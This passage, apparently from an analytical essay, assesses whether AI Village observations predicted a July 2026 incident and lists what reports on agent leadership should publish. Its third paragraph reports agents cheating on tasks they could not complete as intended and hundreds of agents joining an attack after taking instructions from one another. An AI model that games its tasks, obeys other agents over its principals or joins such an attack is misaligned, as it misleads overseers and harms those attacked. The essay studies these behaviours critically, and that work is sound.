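*My pitch for the AI Village* argues that watching agents in the open probably benefits the public and researchers, who can learn about the agents' abilities, tendencies and weaknesses. It also considers the objection that the project could add to AI hype. Stories about leaders are especially open to that objection, because they can make a disorganized group of agents look like a functioning company.

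Sage argues that the Village had already shown many of the dynamics of the July 2026 incident, with agents appointing themselves leaders, dividing work and accepting instructions from each other without a clear reason. The dates support part of this. AI Village lists *What Do We Tell the Humans?* under November 21, 2025, more than seven months before the message board appeared, so Tekofsky's account of o3's habit of claiming ownership can't have been written to fit the incident.

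An earlier example isn't a prediction, though. Tekofsky wrote that the other agents didn't share o3's habit, and her story ends with o3 losing the vote and stepping down. A reader in 2025 could just as reasonably have concluded that self-appointed leaders were rare and that their teammates would reject them. By July 2026 the Village had run for 15 months and produced so many kinds of behavior that some would resemble almost any incident.

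Two behaviors central to the incident were missing from Sage's observations of the Village. Sage says that impossible goals had not driven the Village's agents to desperate strategies, and that it had not seen agents abandon their goals for the good of the group. Wijk and colleagues trace the cheating in the incident largely to tasks that agents could not complete as intended, and describe agents that risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. The Village gave good reason to expect some agents to start coordinating, but much less reason to expect hundreds of them to join an attack.

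Sage could make a stronger case by publishing predictions before its next goal begins. It could name the agents most likely to start assigning work, estimate how many of their instructions the others will carry out, and list behavior it doesn't expect to see. Someone outside the project could then score the predictions against the logs.

### What should a report publish?

A report of an agent taking charge is much easier to judge if it includes the following.

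- **Full logs.** These should include the instructions that nobody answered and the actions that followed each order, so that readers can calculate uptake themselves.
- **All prompts.** Readers need every persona, starting memory and directory listing, as well as any messages from people during the run.
- **The number of runs.** This should cover runs that crashed or that the researchers abandoned, with the reason for each.
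- **The rule for choosing episodes.** Researchers could decide in advance to describe five randomly chosen days, for example, and present any especially striking day separately.
- **Runs without a leader.** Almost none of the forum runs had a dominant instructor, so a report on one of the few exceptions would give a misleading picture of how these agents usually work.
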